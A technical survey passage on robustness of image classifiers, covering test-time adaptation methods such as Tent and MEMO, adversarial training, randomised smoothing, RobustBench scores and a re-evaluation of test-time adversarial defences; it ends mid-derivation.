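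Batch-normalisation adaptation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test images. It has no loss function and takes no gradient steps, and the learned parameters stay where they are. Because estimates from a few images are unreliable, Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored values. If the stored mean is $\mu_s$ and a batch of $n$ test images has mean $\mu_t$, the layer uses

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

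and mixes the variances in the same way. The constant $N$ says how many test images the stored value is worth. Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 on the training images and has a mean of 2 on a batch of 64 test images. With $N=16$, the mixed mean is

$$\frac{16\times 0+64\times 2}{16+64}=1.6.$$

The correction takes the channel's values from 2 units too high to 0.4 units too high. With a single test image instead of 64, the mixed mean would be 2/17, or about 0.12, so the layer would stay close to its stored setting.

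For an ordinary ResNet-50, this change cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. With $N=16$, one image was enough to reach 71.4. Without the stored values ($N=0$), adaptation needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation and 16 to 32 to come close to its best score. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 ImageNet models from a standard software library, and all of them improved, typically by about ten points. The size of the gain suggests that the useful features are still present in the corrupted images and that the network merely scales them incorrectly.

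Nado and colleagues computed the statistics once, on the first batch of each corruption, and reused them for all later batches with only a marginal loss. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from adapting to the shift that the test images share, rather than to the particular images in a batch.

That also explains when the method fails. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, so that a batch had no single shift to correct, the error rate only fell from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, the error rate stayed above 99%. On ImageNet-V2, whose images resemble the training set, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%, because the stored statistics were still right and the new ones were noisier. The method also gave no gain on the network pretrained on 3.5 billion images. It does not work on vision transformers, a newer family of image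 models, because they usually normalise each input separately and so have no batch statistics to replace.

### Entropy minimisation

Correct statistics still leave the network with parameters learned on other data. To improve those without labels, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the model's own confidence. If the model assigns probability $p_c$ to class $c$, the entropy of its prediction is

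$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each test batch, then moves the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ one gradient step to lower the batch's average entropy. The scales and shifts are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen. By default, Tent predicts the batch's labels before it takes the step, so each update first affects the next batch.

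Take a model that gives a photograph a 0.6 probability of being a cat and a 0.4 probability of being a dog. The entropy is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.67\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If an update moves the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.33 nats. The calculation contains no label, so the fall is the same whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. The ordinary training loss, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the right class, would tell the two cases apart. It falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if the animal is a cat and rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is a dog.

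Tent therefore depends on the model being right more often than wrong, and on confident predictions being more accurate than less confident ones. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy rises with confidence on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. When the base model is mostly wrong, making its predictions more confident increases the error. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs, and Tent raised that to 79.8%. A network trained on the house numbers misread only 18.2% of the handwritten digits, and Tent cut that to 10.0% in one pass over the test data.

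At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the base model's error was 40.8%. Updating the normalisation statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%. Tent, which also takes gradient steps, reduced it to 14.3%, so the gradient steps accounted for 3 of the 26.5 points of improvement. On ImageNet-C, Tent's average error was 44.0%, a record in 2020, compared with 49.9% for updating the statistics alone and 50.2% for the best training-time method that used no extra images.

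### Test-time training

Confidence is a signal that the model generates about itself. The rotation task that Sun and colleagues use has a known answer instead, because the computer itself turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network has a shared feature extractor with parameters $\theta_e$, followed by two branches, $\theta_m$ for recognising the object and $\theta_s$ for the rotation. Ordinary training minimises both losses together:

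$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\Big].$$

When a test image $x$ arrives, only the rotation loss is available, and the method lowers it by changing the shared layers:

$$\min_{\theta_e}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_e,\theta_s).$$

The network then classifies $x$ with the new $\theta_e$ and the old $\theta_m$. The episodic version takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and the online version takes one step per image. Unlike Tent, the method requires control over the original training, because a network trained only to classify has no rotation branch.

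Learning to detect rotation helps with recognising objects only if the two tasks need similar changes to the shared layers. A small step of size $\eta$ against the rotation gradient changes the recognition loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\big\rangle,$$

which is a reduction when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. They also measured it in a real network on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, where the agreement between the gradients and the gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.93. Nobody can make this check in deployment, however, because $\nabla\ell_m$ requires the label.

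The rotation task also has to be hard enough for the model to learn something from it. On a set of video frames, adaptation raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but had no effect on aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, and an aeroplane in an empty sky may have no obvious right way up.

### MEMO

MEMO combines confidence with augmentation, works on a finished model and needs only one test image. It makes $B$ altered copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_B$ of the image, using AugMix's operations, averages the model's predictions for them, and minimises the entropy of the average:

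$$\min_\theta\ H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x_i).$$

All the parameters move, by one gradient step. The updated model classifies the original image, and the system then returns to the base model.

MEMO averages the model's predictions across altered copies of an image before computing entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model gives one copy a 0.9 probability of being a cat and another a 0.9 probability of being a dog. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so averaging the two entropies would give a low loss even though the predictions conflict. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two classes. MEMO can therefore lower its loss only by making the predictions agree as well as making them confident. Like confidence, agreement does not guarantee a correct label, but requiring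 it uses the developer's knowledge that the alterations should not change what the image shows.

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same ordinary ResNet-50. Their version of MEMO includes the one-image normalisation update.

| Method | Test images that inform an answer | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9% | 100.0% |
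| Average over altered copies, no adaptation | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3% | 98.4% |
| New normalisation statistics | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1% | 99.4% |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| New normalisation statistics | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7% | 99.8% |
| Tent, episodic | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0% | 99.7% |
| Tent, online | All so far | 54.4 | 57.7% | 99.8% |

On ImageNet-C, where every image in a stream has the same corruption, methods that use many images do much better than those that use one. MEMO's own step improves on one-image statistics by only 1.5 points, though it adds more on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. Episodic Tent does no better than new statistics from a larger batch, so most of Tent's advantage comes from carrying its updates forward. On ImageNet-A, whose images share no common corruption, the error stays above 98% with every method.

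### Collapse

Carrying updates forward also risks collapse, where the model gives every image the same label with full confidence. Such a model is useless, but its entropy is zero, the lowest possible. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in preliminary experiments when they let MEMO keep its updates from one image to the next. Tent makes collapse harder by updating few parameters and requiring the updates to suit a whole batch, but a collapsed model would still have zero entropy on a batch.

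A two-class model shows how adaptation can slide into it. Give each image a score $z$, positive for cat and negative for dog, so that the probability of cat is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose adaptation can change only a bias $b$ that it adds to every score. Since the derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $n$ images changes the bias by

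$$\Delta b=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

If half the images score $+1$ and half score $-1$, the terms cancel and the bias stays at zero, but this balance is unstable. If a chance fluctuation raises the bias to 0.1, the scores become 1.1 and $-0.9$. Each cat then contributes 0.206 and each dog $-0.185$, so the next step raises the bias again. Eventually every dog has a positive score, the model classifies every image as a cat, and further steps only increase its confidence.

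With scores of $+3$ and $-3$, the same fluctuation corrects itself, because each cat contributes 0.128 and each dog $-0.143$. A model that separates the classes clearly can thus tolerate entropy minimisation, but an uncertain one can collapse. Severe shifts make models uncertain, so the risk of collapse is greatest where adaptation could help most. Real networks have many more parameters, but the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, July 2026) describes a similar problem in them. According to a 2025 analysis it cites, the images in a batch can produce such similar entropy gradients that the updates push the model in only a few directions.

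### Forgetting and continual adaptation

A model can also deteriorate without collapsing. In continual adaptation, the model meets one shift after another, with no signal when the shift changes and no resets. The standard test uses the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in a fixed order, with 10,000 images for each. Maharana and colleagues identify two main dangers. Forgetting occurs when updates for the current conditions overwrite the base model's abilities. Error accumulation occurs when the model learns from its own wrong answers, which makes further wrong answers more likely.

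CoTTA, the 2022 method that opened up this line of research, counters forgetting by returning a random selection of parameters to their original values after every update. For each parameter it draws $m$, which is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and sets

$$\theta\leftarrow m\,\theta_0+(1-m)\,\theta.$$

A change made at one step survives $t$ further steps with probability $(1-q)^t$. If $q$ is 0.01, about half of the changes are gone after 69 steps, so the model retains some adaptation to recent conditions without moving too far from the base model. Later methods choose which parameters to restore based on how much the predictions depend on them. To limit error accumulation, CoTTA trains the model on the predictions of a second, slowly changing copy, while other methods skip images whose predictions have high entropy. Maharana and colleagues conclude that the reliable gains come from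 combining a self-training loss with explicit protection against forgetting, and that no single loss is enough.

Sun and colleagues had argued the opposite, that forgetting the training distribution can be an advantage. They compared online test-time training with the method that trains in advance on the original data and the whole unlabelled test set. Online test-time training had less information at every point, yet it had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions and averaged 20.4% error against 22.6%. They attribute this to the other method having to find features that suit both distributions, while their own model needs to suit only the current one.

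The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the same two methods ranked in the opposite order (17.5% against 16.7%) when Wang and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10-C. Even if the explanation is right, it holds only while the shift lasts. A car that adapts to fog needs its old features again when the fog clears. Episodic adaptation avoids forgetting, but the results for Tent show how much of the gain it can lose.

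Newer tests make the changes less regular. Maharana and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which conditions vary in duration and return unpredictably. Some conditions end before the model has seen enough images to adapt, and what it learned from one condition can reduce its accuracy on the next.

### Small and class-skewed batches

Most of these methods treat a test batch as a fair sample of the new conditions. If the batch has few images, the estimated mean and standard deviation are noisy, and the noise passes through every normalisation layer. Larger batches help, but a device may have too little memory to hold them or too little time to collect them.

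A batch dominated by one class causes a different problem, which a larger batch of the same kind does not solve. Suppose a channel has a value of 4 for ships and 0 for everything else. Ships make up a tenth of the training images, so the stored mean is 0.4, and subtracting it leaves a ship with a clear signal of 3.6. If a harbour camera then supplies a batch containing only ships, the batch mean is 4, and subtracting it leaves every ship with a value of 0. Adaptation is meant to remove the effects of the new camera, but here it removes the evidence for "ship".

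Entropy minimisation can add to the damage. In the two-class model above, a batch with 48 cats scoring $+1$ and 16 dogs scoring $-1$ pushes the bias towards cat from the first step, even without any chance fluctuation. Video often produces such batches because neighbouring frames show mostly the same objects. The remedies that Maharana and colleagues describe include computing statistics for each image separately and keeping a small memory of recent test images, balanced across the predicted classes. The second remedy is less effective when those predictions are wrong.

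### When adaptation helps and when it harms

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured how often adaptation backfires under the standard laboratory conditions. They ran three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using batches of 200 images and restarting from the same base model for each combination. The methods were recomputing normalisation statistics, Tent, and their own version of EATA, a 2022 method that applies Tent's update only to images that pass certain filters.

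The early gains held up on average over the 75 conditions. The base model was 73.5% accurate; re-estimating the statistics added 12.2 points, EATA 12.3 and Tent 13.3. As in 2020, re-estimation accounted for most of the improvement. Tent's gain rose from 4 points at the lowest severity to 25 at the highest. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions and the other two methods did so in 7. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the base model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on the slightest change in brightness. Adapting all the time therefore improves average accuracy on this benchmark. But that average gives every severity equal weight, so it is not a reliable guide for a camera that works in good conditions on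 most days, which would have more of the small losses and fewer of the large gains.

Batch size affected Tent differently from the other methods. On a subset of conditions, new statistics improved steadily as the batch grew from 32 to 128 to 512 images, while Tent rose from 83.8% to 85.1% and then fell to 84.8%. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

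Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran each method without a reset through 256 batches that cycled among six severe corruptions. No method collapsed. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent was 2 points more accurate than it had been the first time. This is encouraging about error accumulation, but it tests forgetting only weakly because the stream never returned to clean photographs. The study also did not test a changing mix of classes, the condition most likely to cause trouble.

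EATA differed from new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average, and Guha Majumdar and Saha infer that its filters can leave adaptation almost inactive. In their settings, one filter discards any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, so the filter would reject every image. The result may therefore reflect one badly chosen threshold, and it is weak evidence against selecting images by reliability in general.

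## Defences against worst-case shift that are fixed before the attack

Training on random alterations, as AugMix does, gives little protection against an attacker, who will search for an alteration that training did not cover. Adversarial training runs the attacker's search during training and trains the model to resist what it finds. Randomised smoothing instead masks small perturbations with much larger random noise. Both methods fix the defended function before the attack.

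### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, which minimises the local worst-case risk directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked photographs. Nobody can solve either exactly for a neural network, so the method approximates both with gradient steps. The inner search is projected gradient descent:

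$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

The sign keeps only the direction in which each pixel value should move, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 brightness levels, set $\alpha$ to 2 and repeated the update seven times. Suppose a pixel value starts 5 above its original level and raising it keeps increasing the loss. It moves to 7 above, then to 9, which the projection cuts to 8, and it stays at 8 for the remaining updates.

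One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. With the weights held fixed, apply the update above once to each perturbation.
3. Repeat step 2 until the perturbation has moved seven times.
4. With the perturbations held fixed, compute how the loss changes with each weight and update the weights to lower it.
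5. Throw the perturbations away and take the next batch.

Step 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation where the maximum occurs. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

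Each update to the perturbation requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With $K$ updates, training therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for $K=7$.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) speeds up training by taking one large step instead of seven small ones. Training with it takes only twice as long as ordinary training, according to Wong's lecture notes, *Robust Learning* (2022). But it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 it still classified 84.9% of clean photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy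 was zero. Three modified one-step methods reached robust accuracies between 36% and 42% at that budget. Wong advises that the training attack need only be strong enough to avoid this failure, but the evaluation attack must be very strong. Wong also warns that robust accuracy can fall if training goes on too long, even when ordinary training would do no harm.

### Why it became the standard

Seven gradient steps might not have been enough, because the loss has many local maxima within the budget and the attack could have reached a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that a network robust to projected gradient descent would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

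The wide CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gave the field its first solid baseline. With normal training, it classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. Transfer attacks were less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on a separate adversarially trained copy and 86.0% when they were computed on a normally trained one.

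The conjecture was too strong, at least for plain projected gradient descent. The best of the one-step methods from 2025 scored 51.3% under a 50-step version of the attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, whose gradient-based attacks also use other losses. But adversarial training was the one defence that held up, according to Wong, who recounts that researchers broke seven of the nine empirical defences accepted at a major 2018 conference before the conference took place, and 13 more defences in 2020.

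The defence has this record because it minimises an estimate of the quantity that the evaluation measures, and because it produces an ordinary network with usable gradients, so an attacker has no trick to undo. Many of the broken defences had only made the gradients hard to follow, and their scores collapsed once someone found a way around that. Croce and colleagues, in presenting RobustBench, note that testing new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' public models had become common practice. A new defence therefore has to beat a score that many people have already tried to lower.

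### Randomised smoothing

Even a model that has resisted every known attack may fall to the next one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a proof instead. Take any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$ by a vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

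The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the winning label has probability $p_A>\tfrac12$ under this noise, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is the point that 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below.

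The proof asks which base classifier would lose the most votes when the attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, given only that the winning label had probability $p_A$ before the shift. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the winning label keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. Every other base classifier does at least as well. If $p_A$ is all that one knows about $f$, no larger radius is provable.

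If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $R\approx0.64$. A perturbation of length 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget in this norm, leaves the winning label with at least 61% of the votes. A perturbation of length 0.7 exceeds $R$ and could cut that share to 45%, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel value slightly. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by just under 3 brightness steps, while the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget allows 8.

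Smoothing requires work both before and during deployment. A classifier that has never seen heavy noise will label noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on photographs with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes a variant, denoised smoothing, that avoids training the classifier from scratch. At test time, the system cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per photograph on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

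Producing a label without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies of an ImageNet photograph. But the system returned no label for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies cut that to 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, since a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ may bring the vote close to a tie.

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. With $\sigma=0.25$, the ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate on clean photographs and provably correct on 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it was provably correct on 12% at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. The certified figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack scores are upper bounds, so comparing them directly favours the model without a proof.

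### Current robust accuracy

The models at the top of RobustBench come from adversarial training followed by MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that edits a finished network to damp small variations in its internal features. This happens before deployment, so the result is still a static model. Bunzel gives these scores for the leaders, as of July 2026:

| Test and budget | Most robust model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
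|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Most of the first model's robustness was already present before the editing. Its base network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), scored 73.7%. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, so the records are about two years old. Newer papers mostly report how much a method improves a smaller network. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that adding its method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raises accuracy against an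 ensemble of attacks by 4.99% on CIFAR-10.

Extra training data also raises clean and robust accuracy, and RobustBench marks the models that used it. These models make up 26.5% of the main CIFAR-10 list but only one of the 30 ImageNet models. The mark covers real photographs but not generated ones, so it leaves out some models trained on additional images. For example, an early version of the leaderboard listed its third-placed model as using no extra data, with a note underneath about additional synthetic images.

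### The cost in clean accuracy

The linear models in the cat-and-dog example show why robustness might reduce accuracy. Many pixel values each carry a little evidence about the label, and a model that adds them all up is more accurate on clean photographs. But an attacker can push all of them the wrong way at once, so a robust model has to give up evidence that is useful but easy to overturn. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in real networks or a fault of current training methods.

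Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy by comparing robust models with normally trained ones. Where a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the average loss under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the normal accuracies come from older papers and model libraries. Some of those networks would do better with newer training recipes, so the true loss may be larger. Only two of 184 robust models beat the normal model they were matched with, each by 0.4 points, though many were matched with a model whose architecture was only similar.

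Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Take Mądry and colleagues' network, and assume that its normally trained twin gets every attacked photograph wrong. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, adversarial training gives the higher overall accuracy when

$$87.3\,(1-q)+45.8\,q\;>\;95.2\,(1-q),$$

that is, when $q$ exceeds about 15%. Few classifiers face that many attacks. The case for the robust model therefore usually rests on attacked inputs costing far more than ordinary mistakes, as they would in a malware detector.

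### Protection only against the perturbations used in training

Adversarial training lowers the loss over one set of perturbations and gives no guarantee outside it. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits remained accurate up to the perturbation budget it was trained for, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. The shape of the set matters as well as its size. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can use it all on one pixel value and change that value by 127 brightness steps, far more than an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 allows. An attacker with the $\ell_\infty$ budget can change every value by 8 steps, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other.

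RobustBench's scores do not show this weakness because the leaderboard tests each model under the budget its training targeted. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacked ten of the CIFAR-10 models under three norms and reports that this exposes worst-case failures that would otherwise be missed.

### Cost at scale

An eightfold increase in training computation is manageable for 32-by-32 images. For large networks on ImageNet, researchers have shortened the inner search or the training run. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five attack steps and only ten passes over the data, and its best model reached a robust accuracy of 38.6%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that training at this scale depends on how strong an attack a few steps can produce. It reached 47.6% by replacing strong data augmentation with weak augmentation.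 A low score on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to the training recipe as to any limit of the method. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describe visual robustness as "still largely unsolved" for the much larger commercial models that interpret images and text together.

### What RobustBench's rules leave out

RobustBench's original rules exclude randomised models and models that optimise during inference. Adversarial training is unaffected because it produces an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test.

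Randomised models are hard to evaluate. Their gradients change from run to run, so an attacker who follows a single gradient does not move steadily towards an error. Attackers usually average the gradient over many random draws, but later work showed that this is not always enough. The meaning of robust accuracy is also unclear for these models. If a model labels a perturbed photograph correctly in 70% of runs, the photograph will probably count as robust in a single test, yet an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one error. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can help and that smoothing's certificates depend on it, but they object to ranking randomised models by a test designed for deterministic ones.

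A model that runs an optimisation for each input is hard to attack with gradients, because the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the optimisation. This takes a lot of computation and is often numerically unstable, so testers have usually written losses by hand for the particular defence. Such an attack can be very effective, but it takes expert time and does not carry over to the next model, which makes it unsuitable for a leaderboard.

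Croce and colleagues chose reliable scores over including more defences. They acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard and said they would relax the rules if a dependable standard test appeared. Until then, a defence that optimises at test time needs an attack built specifically for it, and its published robustness is only as credible as that attack.

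## Defences against worst-case shift that act at test time

Adversarial training prepares a model for one set of perturbations chosen in advance and usually lowers its accuracy on clean photographs. Test-time defences seemed able to avoid both problems, but when Croce and colleagues attacked nine published ones in a 2022 study, none made a robust base model more robust. Their slides for the study explain why such defences had looked promising. A defence that responds to each input could leave clean photographs alone, which would preserve accuracy on them, and could change with the attack. Adaptation had also already worked against corruptions. Diffusion purification, which appeared the same year, lost most of its claimed advantage in later tests, though researchers again report high scores for some of its newest variants.

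### Changing the image or the network

Purification by optimisation runs the attacker's method in reverse. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels to raise the classification loss. The defender can't lower that loss directly, because it depends on the unknown label, but can lower an auxiliary loss that needs no label. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021), whose method is called SOAP, looks for the change

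$$\delta_d=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_d}\ L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta)$$

and classifies $x+\delta_d$. In one version, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the difference between the network's outputs for two altered copies of the photograph. Training keeps this difference small on ordinary photographs, so a large difference suggests an attack, and reducing it should undo the damage. SOAP takes five gradient steps for each of eleven budgets $\varepsilon_d$ and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

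Other purifiers use a generative model, which learns what ordinary photographs look like. Defense-GAN, an early example, replaces the input with the closest image that its generator can produce. ADP, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2021, uses a score network $s$, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. It adds random noise $\xi$ and then takes ten steps of varying size $\alpha_i$ in that direction:

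$$x_0=x+\xi,\qquad x_i=x_{i-1}+\alpha_{i-1}\,s(x_{i-1}).$$

ADP repeats this with ten draws of the noise and averages the classifier's probabilities. If attacked photographs are improbable, moving them towards more probable images should remove the perturbation. The defence doesn't require training the purifier on examples of attacks or retraining the classifier.

A third group of defences changes the network. Closed-loop control adds offsets to the activations to bring them back towards a compressed description of normal activations, on the assumption that a perturbation distorts them more at each successive layer. SODEF passes the image's features through a differential equation with stable resting points, so that a small displacement of the features should shrink towards zero. Dent and similar methods instead update the network's parameters, and some defences do this using the whole batch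 they must classify.

All these designs rely on attacked inputs looking abnormal by some measure the defender can compute. Attacks aimed only at the classifier may produce such inputs, but a white-box attacker also knows the measure and can search for a perturbation that still causes an error after the correction.

### Nine defences attacked again

Croce and colleagues attacked the nine defences on CIFAR-10 with white-box access and the usual budget of 8/255, in most cases using 1,000 test images. They tested closed-loop control at 2/255 instead, because its developers had reported only 11% robust accuracy at 8/255. In the table, the base model is the same network without the test-time step, and the last column gives running time relative to that network.

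| Defence | What it does at test time | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Base model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (Kang) | Moves features towards a stable point | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence (Wu) | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier (Hwang) | Changes the image until a second network accepts it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
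| Natural supervision (Mao) | Changes the image to restore agreement between altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra) | Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ATLD+ (Qian) | Takes one step towards an image that a second network accepts as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| SOAP (Shi) | Lowers an auxiliary loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
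| ADP (Yoon) | Adds noise and moves towards more probable images | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Closed-loop control (Chen), at 2/255 | Adds offsets to activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The first five defences used adversarially trained base models. Their developers claimed gains of roughly 3 to 13 points over those models, but under the new attacks none of the defences beat its base model and four did worse.

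The evidence that these defences do harm is weaker than the evidence that they do not help. Three of the four losses are two points or less, measured on about 1,000 photographs, and the attacks on the defence and on the base model were not identical. The hedge defence lowered one network's score by two points but changed two others by no more than 0.2 points. The test of natural supervision used batches of 50 photographs instead of 512 so that it would fit on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence. AID-purifier is the clearest case of harm, with losses of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

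Defences on weak base models kept some gain. ADP raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, and a later team measured almost the same figure. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had reached 45.8% in 2017, with no extra computation per photograph. On a set of house-number photographs, AID-purifier raised its base model's score from 10.5% to 29.1%. The defended model's score fell to 25.0% under a longer attack, while Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

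### Gradients hidden by iteration

Write $g$ for the purifier and $f$ for the classifier. An attacker who wants to know how each pixel affects the final loss needs the chain rule:

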